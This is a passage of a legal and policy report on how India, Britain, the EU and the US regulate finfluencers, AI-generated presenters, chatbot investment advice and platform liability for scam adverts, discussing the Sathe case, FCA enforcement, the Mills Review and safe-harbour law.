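The academy called itself a "victim of regulatory vacuum" and said it was a training institution, not a finfluencer, because it earned nothing from its social media channels, according to Business Today's *Victim of regulatory vacuum* (2025). Its lawyer compared live charts to the hands-on training of medical students. The Securities Appellate Tribunal (2026) accepted that live demonstrations may teach better than theory, but said the issue was whether an unregistered person could show live prices and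 make recommendations. Sathe's regular disclaimers that he was not giving tips did not help him, because SEBI looked at what he was trying to persuade students to do, as Outlook Money's *Sebi bars finfluencer Avadhut Sathe from stock market* reports.

On 22 January 2026 the tribunal found a case to answer but cut the deposit to ₹100 crore. It took into account that ₹166 crore had gone to taxes and donations and that another ₹100 crore was in fixed assets, which it barred the academy from selling. The Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal on 16 March. SEBI's final order, dated 23 October, told Sathe and the academy to refund the full ₹546.17 crore and pay ₹67.87 crore in interest. It also banned them from the securities markets for two years or until they comply with the refund order, whichever is later. According to EconoTimes' *SEBI Orders ₹546.17 Crore Refund From Avadhut Sathe Trading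 Academy* (2026), the official who signed the order reasoned that a stock tip can sway an investor even in the middle of a lesson.

The order also forbids them to use live or historical data to indicate where a particular security's price is heading, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI Orders Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy To Refund ₹546.17 Cr*. They had 45 days from receiving the order to appeal to the tribunal. SEBI fined the academy ₹6 crore, Sathe ₹4 crore and his wife Gouri Sathe, the other director, ₹1.5 crore. It did not find that she gave any advice herself, but penalised her for inadequate oversight.

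Participants may wait a long time for their money. The academy told the tribunal that it had only about ₹4 crore in the bank when SEBI froze its accounts. SEBI has started a criminal prosecution because, it says, the academy never made the reduced deposit. IANS's *SEBI launches criminal proceedings against Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy, founder* (2026) reports that a special court in Mumbai took up the case on 19 November 2026 and that the offence carries up to ten years in prison. If the academy's account of its finances is accurate, selling everything it owns would cover less than a fifth of the refund.

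### Britain's ban on unapproved promotions

Section 21 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act bans unapproved financial promotions, so a finfluencer can break the law without giving investment advice. Some journalism is exempt. The ban covers informal posts too, and under the FCA's social media guidance even a meme can count as a promotion.

Prosecutors must prove that the message was an invitation or inducement to invest, that it had a commercial purpose such as a fee, and that it was not approved. They do not have to show that the speaker lied or knew about the law, or that anyone lost money. Defendants can escape conviction by showing that they reasonably believed an authorised firm had approved the message, or that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Carrying on a regulated activity, such as advising on investments, without authorisation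 is a separate offence with the same maximum sentence.

In February 2026 a London court sentenced seven influencers with about 4.5 million Instagram followers between them. Each had admitted one count of communicating unauthorised promotions for a foreign exchange trading scheme, according to MPA (2026). The court fined five of them a total of £7,082 and gave the other two discharges. The largest fine, £3,750, went to Lauren Goodger, a reality television star. All seven also had to pay costs, which totalled £14,415, about twice the fines.

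These sums are small for such a large audience, and the fines alone would hardly deter an influencer who can earn more from one post. A criminal conviction may deter more, since a celebrity can lose advertising work because of it. Prosecutors also had an easier task than in a fraud case because they did not have to prove that the influencers knew whether the scheme was sound.

The FCA announced in April 2026 that Aaron Chalmers, who appeared in the reality show *Geordie Shore*, had pleaded guilty to illegal promotions on social media. It had also begun criminal proceedings against two other people for similar offences and sent warning letters to four more.

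The FCA took 74 enforcement actions against finfluencers in 2025, up from 27 in 2024. Baxter's *FCA finfluencer enforcement action increases 174% in 2025* reports these figures, which the comparison site BrokerChooser obtained through a freedom of information request. The FCA took six actions in 2021 and four in 2022. The count includes cease and desist letters, public warnings, interviews under caution, arrests and criminal cases. A letter takes much less work than a prosecution, so the rise doesn't measure convictions. It shows that the FCA is contacting or naming more finfluencers, though one person may account for several actions.

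### The American tests

Under the US Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act excludes publishers of "bona fide" newspapers or financial publications of general and regular circulation. This exclusion protects many finfluencers because of how the Supreme Court interpreted it in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration, partly because of his criminal convictions. The Court held that he could do so because the newsletters were impersonal, contained genuine commentary rather than disguised promotion, and went out to the public regularly, not in response to particular market events.

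A finfluencer who posts the same weekly commentary to everyone can therefore name shares and charge for subscriptions without registering. This protection weakens when the advice is tailored to individual subscribers. In 2000 a federal court in Chicago let the SEC pursue an online stock picker known as "Tokyo Joe" as an adviser, partly because he allegedly answered subscribers' individual questions by email.

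Sathe would have had a better defence in the United States than in India, but it could still have failed. His classes gave everyone the same tips, which an American court might call impersonal. But he gave them during live trading to a limited group of paying students, unlike a newsletter of general and regular circulation. False testimonials would be fraud in the United States too if the SEC could connect them to trading in securities and show the required state of mind.

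Under Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act, anyone paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer to publicise a security must disclose the payment and its amount. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million over an Instagram post about a crypto token. The post carried the tag "#ad" and told readers it was not financial advice, but did not mention that she had received $250,000. The SEC did not need to show that she had given advice. British rules have covered most crypto promotions since October 2023, and under the current rules the same post would probably need an authorised firm's approval, even if it disclosed the fee.

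Section 17(b) does not apply when a broker pays a finfluencer to praise its app without mentioning any security. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, can still act against the broker. In 2024 FINRA fined the brokerage M1 Finance $850,000, partly because influencers the firm had paid made claims that were not fair and balanced.

### Who speaks when the presenter is AI

Sathe, the seven British influencers, Chalmers and Kardashian are all real people who spoke under their own names, so investigators could start with a known person and look for evidence of what they had sold. SEBI searched Sathe's campus and home and seized phones and laptops. Much of the conduct also predates cheap, convincing AI presenters, because cases take years to reach court. The allegedly invented "professors" of the Morocoin clubs are closer to a synthetic finfluencer, and in that case the SEC charged the companies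 behind them.

None of the rules above requires a human presenter. They apply to legal persons, meaning individuals and companies, and not to AI systems. Under Section 21 of the British Act, to "communicate" includes causing a communication to be made, which covers someone who sets up an AI presenter and lets it post. In the United States, the *Janus* test of ultimate authority over a statement gives the same result. The speaker is therefore normally the operator who controls the account. The company that built the video generator would rarely count as the speaker because it does not control what the account publishes.

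Automation matters more when a regulator must prove the operator's state of mind. If software writes and posts a false claim that nobody reads first, the SEC may struggle to prove the intent or recklessness that Rule 10b-5 requires, and it cannot rely on the software's "intent" instead. Regulators can avoid this problem by using rules that do not require intent, such as the British promotion ban or the registration duties.

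Suppose first that an anonymous Instagram account sells access to a private group and shows an AI-generated woman in an office who names three shares to buy every morning. The recommendations are the operator's, and the regulator's main problem is to prove who the operator is. Payment records are often the best lead. In a case about tips sold over Telegram, SEBI's *Order in the matter of Mr. Yash Garg* describes bank entries that mentioned trading tips and profit sharing. Similar records could identify an operator who never appears on camera. Once SEBI identifies the operator, it must prove that this person gave recommendations for pay without registration. The FCA would need to prove an inducement, a business purpose and the lack of approval.

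The operator of such an account may also commit fraud in a way a human presenter might not. If the AI woman says that she made 40% last year, the statement is false unless it reflects somebody's real trades, because she has no money and no account. In the United States, a regulator would have to show that the claim was material, that it was connected with securities trading and that the operator knew it was invented. Proving that knowledge should be easy if the operator wrote the script.

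If a company instead runs "an AI analyst" under its own name and clearly labels every video, viewers know that the company is behind the videos and that no human is talking. The label removes one possible deception but does not replace a licence. SEBI gave no weight to Sathe's statements that he was not giving tips, and a label saying that the tipster is software is even less relevant to whether it gives tips. In Britain, the company would need authorisation or approval if the videos induced people to invest and served its business.

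American law would probably be the most lenient towards this persona. *Lowe* protects impersonal, regular and genuine commentary, and its reasoning depends more on the nature of the publication than on whether the author is human. The company could lose that protection if it secretly owned the shares it praised, or if the persona started answering followers' individual questions, as a chatbot would. The SEC would have to show that the videos were not a genuine publication before it could treat the company as an unregistered adviser.

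A licensed adviser might use an AI double, recording a few minutes of video from which software produces a daily market update in the adviser's face and voice. This meets the usual definition of a deepfake, since the adviser never spoke the words, but it impersonates nobody. The adviser and the firm are the speakers and already hold a licence, so a regulator must prove a breach of the conduct rules. The FCA would ask whether the video was fair, clear and not misleading. SEBI could ask for the research report behind a trading call. Not having watched the video would be a poor defence, because the adviser chose to publish it. SEBI penalised Gouri Sathe for inadequate oversight of a business, although it had not found that she gave any advice there.

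An adviser's legitimate AI double could also help impostors, because followers who are used to seeing it have less reason to suspect a stranger's copy. A firm that uses such a double should publish a list of the accounts on which it appears.

The last kind of operator says that its persona only sells advertising and gives no advice. Suppose an AI character with two million followers talks about saving money, and a trading platform pays for a mention. British law treats both the operator and the platform as communicating the message, because the operator publishes it and the platform causes it to be published. This is close to the case of the seven influencers, who promoted the scheme for others. The FCA would have to prove that the mention induced people to invest and that no authorised firm had approved it. The payment would show that the mention had a business purpose.

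In the United States, the SEC would have to prove that an issuer, underwriter or dealer paid for the character to describe a security and that the post did not disclose the amount. In India, a registered broker could not pay for a mention if the character also gave tips or claimed returns, and SEBI would pursue the broker if it did. The operator has a better argument if its only income comes from adverts that the social media platform selects and inserts. It is hard to say that the operator communicates adverts it does not choose and may not see, so responsibility shifts towards the advertiser and possibly the platform.

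## Investment advice from AI systems

Unlike an AI persona on Instagram, which gives every viewer the same tip, a chatbot can ask about an investor's age, savings and plans and then answer that person individually. Who is responsible for the answer depends mainly on who provides the chatbot. Regulators in India, Britain, the EU and the United States broadly agree that a licensed firm is responsible when it uses AI to advise its clients. If an investor asks a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT what to buy, no licensed firm is involved, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone needs a licence.

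### Licensed firms that use AI

India has the most explicit rule. Regulation 16C, which SEBI added in February 2025 to its regulations for licensed firms, makes a firm that uses AI tools "solely responsible" for protecting investors' data, for the output it relies on and for complying with the law. This applies whether the firm built or bought the tools, and "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption".

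Suppose a small research firm in Mumbai buys software to draft its stock reports, and the software confuses two companies with similar names. The firm cannot defend itself before SEBI by blaming the supplier, even if nobody at the firm could have known why the software made the mistake. It can probably claim its losses from the supplier under their contract, because Regulation 16C does not change private agreements. But a small firm may have little power to negotiate such a claim with a large AI company, and SEBI cannot use Regulation 16C against a supplier it does not regulate.

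SEBI also requires registered advisers and research analysts to tell clients how much they use AI. In June 2025 it published draft guidelines that would require firms to put senior managers with technical knowledge in charge of AI models, test the models before and after launch, and keep records for at least five years. The draft proposed lighter rules for AI that firms use only internally.

Britain gets a similar result without an AI-specific rule. In November 2026 the FCA told firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for AI systems, whether they build or buy them, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and what controls it needs. Two general regimes support this. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a business,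 and the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The Consumer Duty is a little more forgiving than India's Regulation 16C because it judges a firm by what a prudent firm would reasonably have done, while Regulation 16C covers the output itself and does not mention care.

In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued a statement on AI in retail investment services. ESMA reminded firms that their duties under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, still apply when they use AI. Firms must act in clients' best interests, recommend only suitable investments and keep their management responsible. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. This is a realistic risk because an adviser can easily paste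 a client's details into a chatbot and pass on the answer as his own.

In July 2023 the US SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers who use predictive technology in dealing with investors to find any conflict of interest that puts the firm's interests first, and then eliminate or neutralise it. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The proposal defined the technology so broadly that critics said it would cover an ordinary spreadsheet. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others.

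In 2022, three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's affiliated bank profited by lending out that cash, and the firm's own analysis showed that holding it would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The SEC based its charges on what Schwab had told clients. Under the 2023 proposal, Schwab would have had to remove the conflict or its effect even if it had disclosed the conflict honestly. Without that rule, the SEC relies on advisers' existing duties of loyalty and care, and on a 2020 rule that requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend investments.

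### When information becomes advice

These duties apply only to regulated firms. Whether a chatbot company is regulated depends on what counts as advice, and European and American law approach that question differently.

European law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment. The recommendation must be made to someone as an investor, and the adviser must either present it as suitable for that person or base it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public doesn't count. *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA (Mills, 2026), describes a similar distinction in Britain between regulated advice, which involves a personal recommendation, and guidance, which provides information or narrows the options.

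In Britain, the personal recommendation test has applied since 2018 to firms that already hold an FCA authorisation. Anyone else faces an older and wider test, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the adviser knows nothing about the client's circumstances. Most chatbot developers would presumably face the wider test.

American law defines an investment adviser broadly but excludes publishers, an exclusion the Supreme Court interpreted in *Lowe v. SEC*. A chatbot could hardly rely on that exclusion, because it answers each user individually when asked, so its advice is neither impersonal nor regularly published. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on free speech grounds, but even they accepted that the state can license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand".

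The American definition of an investment adviser covers only those in the business of advising on securities for compensation. A developer's better arguments would be that its business is selling a general tool and that nobody pays it for investment advice. SEC staff guidance from 1987 makes these arguments harder, because it counts any economic benefit as compensation and treats people as being in the business if they give specific investment advice more than rarely. A developer that sells subscriptions to a chatbot that recommends particular shares every day could meet both conditions, but the question appears to be untested in court.

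### A conversation about £20,000

Suppose Hannah, a saver in Britain, pays for a general-purpose chatbot. In answer to her questions, it tells her that an index fund holds the shares in a market index, and that over ten years shares have usually returned more than bonds but have fallen further in bad years. A person could give both answers for a living in Britain without regulatory permission. Even the opinion that young savers should favour shares would be generic advice, which is outside the regulatory perimeter because it names no particular investment. SEC staff take a wider view of what counts as advice about securities, but general remarks to the public would usually fall within the publisher exclusion.

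Hannah then asks for cheap funds that track global shares, and the chatbot names three with their annual charges. These are particular investments, but listing facts about them is not advice if the chatbot expresses no view on their merits. If it adds that one of the three is clearly the best buy, it is no longer only giving facts. An unauthorised human who said this in the course of an advice business would probably be giving regulated advice under the wider British test, even if they knew nothing about Hannah.

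In her fourth question, Hannah says that she is 34, has no debts, wants to buy a flat in about six years and would panic if she lost a third of her money. She asks what she should do. The chatbot tells her to put £12,000 into the second fund on the list and keep £8,000 in a savings account. This is the first answer that would be regulated advice under every test if a human gave it as a business, because it names an investment, tells her to buy it and relies on her circumstances. An American court could not call it impersonal, and in India someone who gave it for a fee would need to register with SEBI.

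Ending with "this is not financial advice" would help no more than Sathe's disclaimers did, and it would not matter that the advice was sensible. A licensed adviser would also have to ask about Hannah's income, pension and emergency savings before recommending anything, and would probably question whether someone who needs the money in six years should hold so much in shares.

If Hannah tells the chatbot to place the order through her brokerage account, it starts to arrange a deal, which is a separate regulated activity. The chatbot's memory can also make the earlier steps harder to tell apart. If she mentioned the flat a month ago, the order in which it lists the three funds may already reflect her plans, although she can't see this on the screen. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA has acknowledged that the personalised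 context language models carry can make the legal questions harder.

The FCA nevertheless regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Two legal arguments could support this distinction. A developer whose product also writes poems and fixes code may not be carrying on the business of advising. British law also exempts some written advice in services that provide regularly updated information, if advising on investments is not the service's main purpose, though that exemption suits a newspaper's website better than a chatbot that tailors its answer to Hannah. The solicitor Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's conclusion needs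 serious scrutiny, though he accepts there are legal complications. He has a point, because the wording of the wider test easily covers the fourth answer. The FCA's position is easier to defend on whether anyone is in the business of giving that advice, and if so, who.

### How many investors ask chatbots

The FCA surveyed 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026, all of whom owned investments or were considering buying them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The survey excluded people with no interest in investing, so this figure does not apply to young adults in general. "Help" could mean anything from explaining a term to choosing a share. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice,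 2026) gives the figure as 40%.

Surveys by the broker eToro asked more directly about choosing investments. In 2025 they found that between 13% and 19% of retail investors used AI tools to pick or adjust their holdings. eToro has a commercial interest in the trend, but its figures are probably closer to the share of people who get as far as asking something like Hannah's fourth question.

The consulting firm Yonder surveyed a broader group of 5,026 British financial services consumers for the FCA in April 2026. Mills reports that about 26% trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. When the survey described someone getting advice on investment options from such a tool, only 40% of respondents correctly said that there was no formal way to seek redress. The other 60% were wrong or unsure. Clients of authorised advisers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free,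 and many chatbot users may assume they can too.

### How good the answers are

The consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and similar subjects to six AI tools in 2025. Its experts scored the tools between 55% and 71%. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit for these tax-free British savings accounts. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out the error, and someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

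Researchers who ask for whole portfolios have reported more favourable results. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in characteristics such as risk tolerance, home country, gender and experience. The models generally adjusted the risk to the investor, and the portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed benchmarks. The researchers found no sign of gender discrimination, which other studies have found among human advisers.

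Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) found in the four studies in *Biased echoes* that AI models' investment advice raised portfolio risk in five ways, including concentration in particular countries and sectors, chasing recent trends and higher fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly helped.

The two results are compatible. A portfolio tilted towards American shares and popular industries would have performed well over the past decade, so the good historical performance in the first study may partly reflect the same concentration that *Biased echoes* counts as a risk. That performance is therefore weak evidence that the advice will serve investors well in future. This concern does not apply to the first study's finding that the models matched risk to the investor.

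*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) describes a laboratory study in which 64 participants discussed investments with AI advisers. The advisers were good at drawing out people's preferences but struggled when those preferences conflicted, as a wish for growth and a fear of losses might. Participants also trusted an outgoing adviser more, even though it gave worse advice. The study is small, but it suggests that investors can't be relied on to notice bad advice and stop using the chatbot.

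All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably make fewer factual mistakes like the one about the ISA allowance, but people will not necessarily be better at judging their advice. None of the studies measured whether people who follow a chatbot's advice end up with more money than they otherwise would. Mediocre advice may benefit someone who would have left £20,000 in a low-interest account but harm someone who would have bought a cheap global fund.

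### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He started in late 2025, and the FCA launched the review publicly in January 2026. His team received 140 written submissions and commissioned the Yonder survey. The FCA published the review on 6 July 2026, according to its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

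Mills describes five roles a person can play as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts alongside it. A consultant lets AI compare options and recommend one but makes the decision. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer watches while AI acts within agreed limits. Mills concludes that existing rules generally work well for the first three roles but come under strain in the last two. The perimeter is an exception because it is already under pressure in the earlier roles. Hannah is still in the consultant role when she receives her fourth answer, which already raises the legal difficulty.

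He found the perimeter "broadly sound" because it depends on activities, not technology. A firm that gives advice with AI faces the same tests as one that gives it by telephone. General-purpose models outside the perimeter put pressure on it because they can influence what people buy without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. People may therefore lack legal protection when these models influence their decisions. Licensed firms also compete with these tools under stricter rules. As developers add subscription tiers, referral fees and paid placement, businesses very like regulated ones could become established before regulators adapt.

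The competition problem is clearest in targeted support, a recent British regime that lets authorised firms suggest investments to groups of people with common characteristics. A bank using it could tell Hannah what people like her might consider, but a general-purpose chatbot can tell her what she should do, and its developer does not have the bank's obligations. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional regulated advice, so Mills also sees a benefit in chatbots that reach the rest. He suggests that the FCA might later let licensed firms use AI to give more individualised recommendations, once the risk of errors has fallen.

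His main short-term recommendation is a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. It would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would work out how the advice boundary applies to conversations and when a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business", the question Hannah's fourth answer left open. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or make no change.

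Mills suggests that the FCA seek more powers in the longer term. One would let it directly use the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can set rules for a particular activity without requiring a full licence. Another would let it enforce consumer protection law under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, as the competition authority already does.

Industry groups welcomed the review. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers who compete with chatbots, stressed a level playing field for regulated firms, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance firm, doubted that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would close the advice gap without a real understanding of each client.

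### What the FCA has done since July

The FCA gave its main response on 19 October 2026, in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. Grice reports that she also asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of financial information and advice from their models. According to EconoTimes, the FCA set no deadline for these disclaimers.

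Disclaimers address the misunderstanding that the surveys found. A clear notice might tell many of the 60% that they have no ombudsman to turn to, but they would still lack that protection. And if users trust a confident adviser regardless of its quality, a standard disclaimer at the end of each answer may soon have little effect.

On the same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for firms, without adding requirements. Rusu criticised tools with no defined purpose, tools that exclude vulnerable customers and tools whose makers overstate what they can do. Such overstatements can become AI-washing if the firm repeats them to investors.

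Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This is consistent with the short-term part of Mills's perimeter recommendation, because he thought guidance could clarify the boundary without new legislation, but it fits poorly with his longer-term suggestion that the FCA should ask for more powers.

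On 24 November the FCA warned technology companies that some AI agents will need authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as their makers add features. These agents can act for a customer as well as answer questions. Calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. Albu lists financial advice, financial promotions, credit broking and payment services among the activities that may need permission.

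The FCA was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, so it has been firmest about the last step in Hannah's conversation, where the chatbot places the order. But the fourth answer may matter more to her savings, because the order carries out a choice the chatbot has already made. The FCA also issued guidance for consumers, who can require an agent to get approval for each transaction or let it act within set limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers but has not set a date.

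The period Mills recommended for the perimeter review ends on 6 January 2027. Reports of the October and November announcements mention no separate review of general-purpose models. The FCA may be doing this work under another name, but so far it has said publicly what chatbot developers should disclose and left open whether any of them need a licence.

### Should chatbot developers need a licence?

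The simplest argument for extending the perimeter is that the same service should face the same rules. A person who gave Hannah her fourth answer as a business without permission could go to prison, and a licensed adviser who gave it carelessly could owe her compensation. Under the FCA's current view, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot faces neither consequence, although the chatbot may give such answers to far more people than any adviser could.

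Paid placement strengthens the argument for licensing developers. If a fund manager paid a developer to put its fund first in Hannah's list, she would have no way of knowing. Since 2013, British rules have barred financial advisers from taking commission from product providers for recommending retail investments. But stopping paid placement may not require a licence for developers, because a paid mention that induces people to invest is probably already a financial promotion, which an authorised firm would have to approve. The regulatory gap is wider for unpaid advice, where the problems are poor quality and the lack of redress.

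Developers could reply that the easiest way to comply with a licensing rule is to have their chatbots refuse questions like Hannah's. The chatbot would suggest that she see an adviser, whom she may be unable to afford, and she might turn to a finfluencer instead. The strength of this argument depends on whether chatbot advice is better than what people would otherwise rely on, which no study has yet measured. Developers also might not all refuse, since some might accept the duties if investors would pay for a regulated service.

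A rule covering every model developer would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer of such a model may never know that someone has asked it about shares, and has no customer relationship in which to check suitability. A sensible rule would therefore apply to whoever runs the chatbot service, not to everyone who trains a model. It would not protect people who run their own models, but probably few novice investors do so.

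Others see no need to move the regulatory perimeter because they think it already covers the conduct. Fatchett believes the FCA should look again at whether chatbots are giving regulated advice under current law. A test case could settle the point faster than legislation, but if the FCA won, full authorisation requirements would suddenly apply to products that were not designed to meet them. If it lost, Parliament would have to decide anyway. General consumer law is another route, though the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, has said that how well this law works against harm from AI can depend on the context.

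In the United States, a licensing requirement would also raise the free speech question that the majority in *Lowe* avoided by deciding the case on the wording of the statute. A developer could argue that the chatbot's answers are protected speech. The SEC could reply that governments have long been allowed to license professionals who give clients tailored advice.

The Designated Activities Regime looks like the best fit for Britain. The Treasury could designate personalised investment recommendations by AI services as an activity with its own short set of rules. These might require operators to disclose payments from product providers, keep records of their recommendations and give users a way to complain. Hannah would then have someone to hold responsible, and the operator would not have to meet all the requirements for an advice firm. The Treasury would have to make regulations first,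 and the FCA has said it will not press for legislative change.

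## When platforms are shielded from liability for scams

Most of the scams described so far reached their victims through third-party platforms. Cryptoaiml's operators allegedly worked through WhatsApp, and the shareholders suing Ostin blame sponsored adverts on Instagram and Facebook. Investigators often cannot find the fraudsters, so victims and the people whose faces fraudsters copy have begun to sue the platforms. These lawsuits depend largely on safe harbours, which are rules that shield a platform from liability for what its users post, often on conditions.

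### Host, seller and co-author

A platform is a passive host when it stores and displays a user's message without influencing it, as WhatsApp does with the chat groups in these cases. It is a seller of advertising space when it takes money to show the message to people it selects, as Instagram does when it runs a sponsored video of a fake Elon Musk. It is a co-author when it supplies some of the words or pictures, so Instagram would also be a co-author of the video's caption if its software wrote it.

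Even for ordinary posts, few social networks are as passive as a noticeboard, because an algorithm decides what each user sees first. Courts disagree about how much this affects the platforms' liability.

### Safe harbours in the US, the EU and India

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online service providers from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, as Lopez explains in a commentary on a lawsuit against Meta. The protection applies even if the platform knows about the content, so Facebook can normally leave a scam post up after a victim reports it and still win in court. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as a provider of it. To decide whether a platform is responsible, the federal appeals court for the western states asks whether it materially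 contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal prosecutions, but it has no exception for civil suits by agencies such as the SEC.

In the EU, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts a host from liability for illegal content if it does not know of the content and removes it quickly after finding out. According to the law firm De Bandt, the host must also be neutral, and it loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. A related article bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users post.

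Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects a platform from liability if it only provides access to a communication system, or if it does not start a transmission, choose its recipient or alter its content. The platform must also exercise due diligence and must not have aided the offence. It loses protection if it knows about unlawful content and fails to remove it, but in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a platform counts as knowing only after a court order or government notice, so a victim's report is not enough. In February 2026 the government cut the time for obeying these orders and notices from 36 hours to three.

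| Platform's role | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive host | Keeps the shield even if it knows of the scam | Keeps the shield until it knows and fails to act | Keeps the shield until it disobeys an order or neglects due diligence |
| Seller that targets adverts | Usually keeps the shield, but not against its own promises | Lost the shield in recent German and Polish rulings, which are open to appeal | Unsettled |
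| Co-author | Loses the shield for what it helped create | Loses the shield | Probably loses the shield |

Indian law is unsettled on whether platforms are shielded from liability for adverts, because judges of the Delhi High Court have taken different approaches. In 2020 the court held that Section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive platforms. In 2023 it held that Google could not rely on Section 79 if the keywords Google sold to advertisers infringed trade marks.

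### The argument for the shield

Defenders of safe harbours argue that platforms cannot check everything people post. Meta told an American court in September 2026 that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That limit plainly applies to ordinary posts, but adverts come from paying accounts and are reviewed before they run. Bhatia (2026), in *Meta Loses Its DSA Shield Over Deepfake Ads*, argues that adverts are the easy case because the platform already holds the finished picture or video and has time to examine it. His company sells deepfake detection, so he has an interest in the point, but the FCA's finding that 66% of the illegal adverts came from names on its public list supports him without relying on detection. Fraudsters still disguise adverts and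 open new accounts, which may excuse a platform for missing a well-hidden scam but not for failing to check.

The second premise is that liability would make platforms remove lawful speech. A platform that pays for every scam it misses, and pays nothing for an honest post it deletes, will delete too much. Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns of this in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*. With adverts, platforms have the opposite incentive, because they lose a sale each time they reject one. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*, describe internal documents obtained by Reuters, which indicate that Meta takes down a suspected scam advert only if its system estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the system's estimates are accurate, that threshold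 makes sense only for a company that considers wrongly blocking one honest advert 19 times as bad as running one scam (95 divided by 5).

Liability would lower that threshold, and some honest advertisers would lose business. But they can prove who they are and appeal, which the anonymous author of a political post may not want to do.

The last premise is that the fraudster is the wrongdoer. Johnson (2026) argues in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* that governments should focus on the people behind scam adverts and keep liability tied to what a platform knows. But pursuing fraudsters abroad often ends in a default judgment that is never paid. The law also commonly holds more than one person responsible for the same loss, and the platform that sold the advert can be found and was paid by the fraudster.

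### What platforms earn

According to the Reuters documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta told Reuters the estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. The documents also put the number of scam adverts shown to users at about 15 billion a day, which works out to four or five for each of the more than three billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

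A study published by KommAustria, the Austrian media regulator, found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic adverts on Meta's platforms in three months. The 83,216 investment adverts among them reached an audience of nearly 127 million across the EU, counting people more than once. But investment fraud made up only 13% of the total, while online gambling made up 71%. The $16 billion therefore should not be treated as earnings from fake advisers, and no published figure shows how much of it came from them.

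Losses are also hard to count. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Many victims never report a loss, and some of these scams probably started with a friend request or a message, which earns the platform nothing directly.

### European rulings on control

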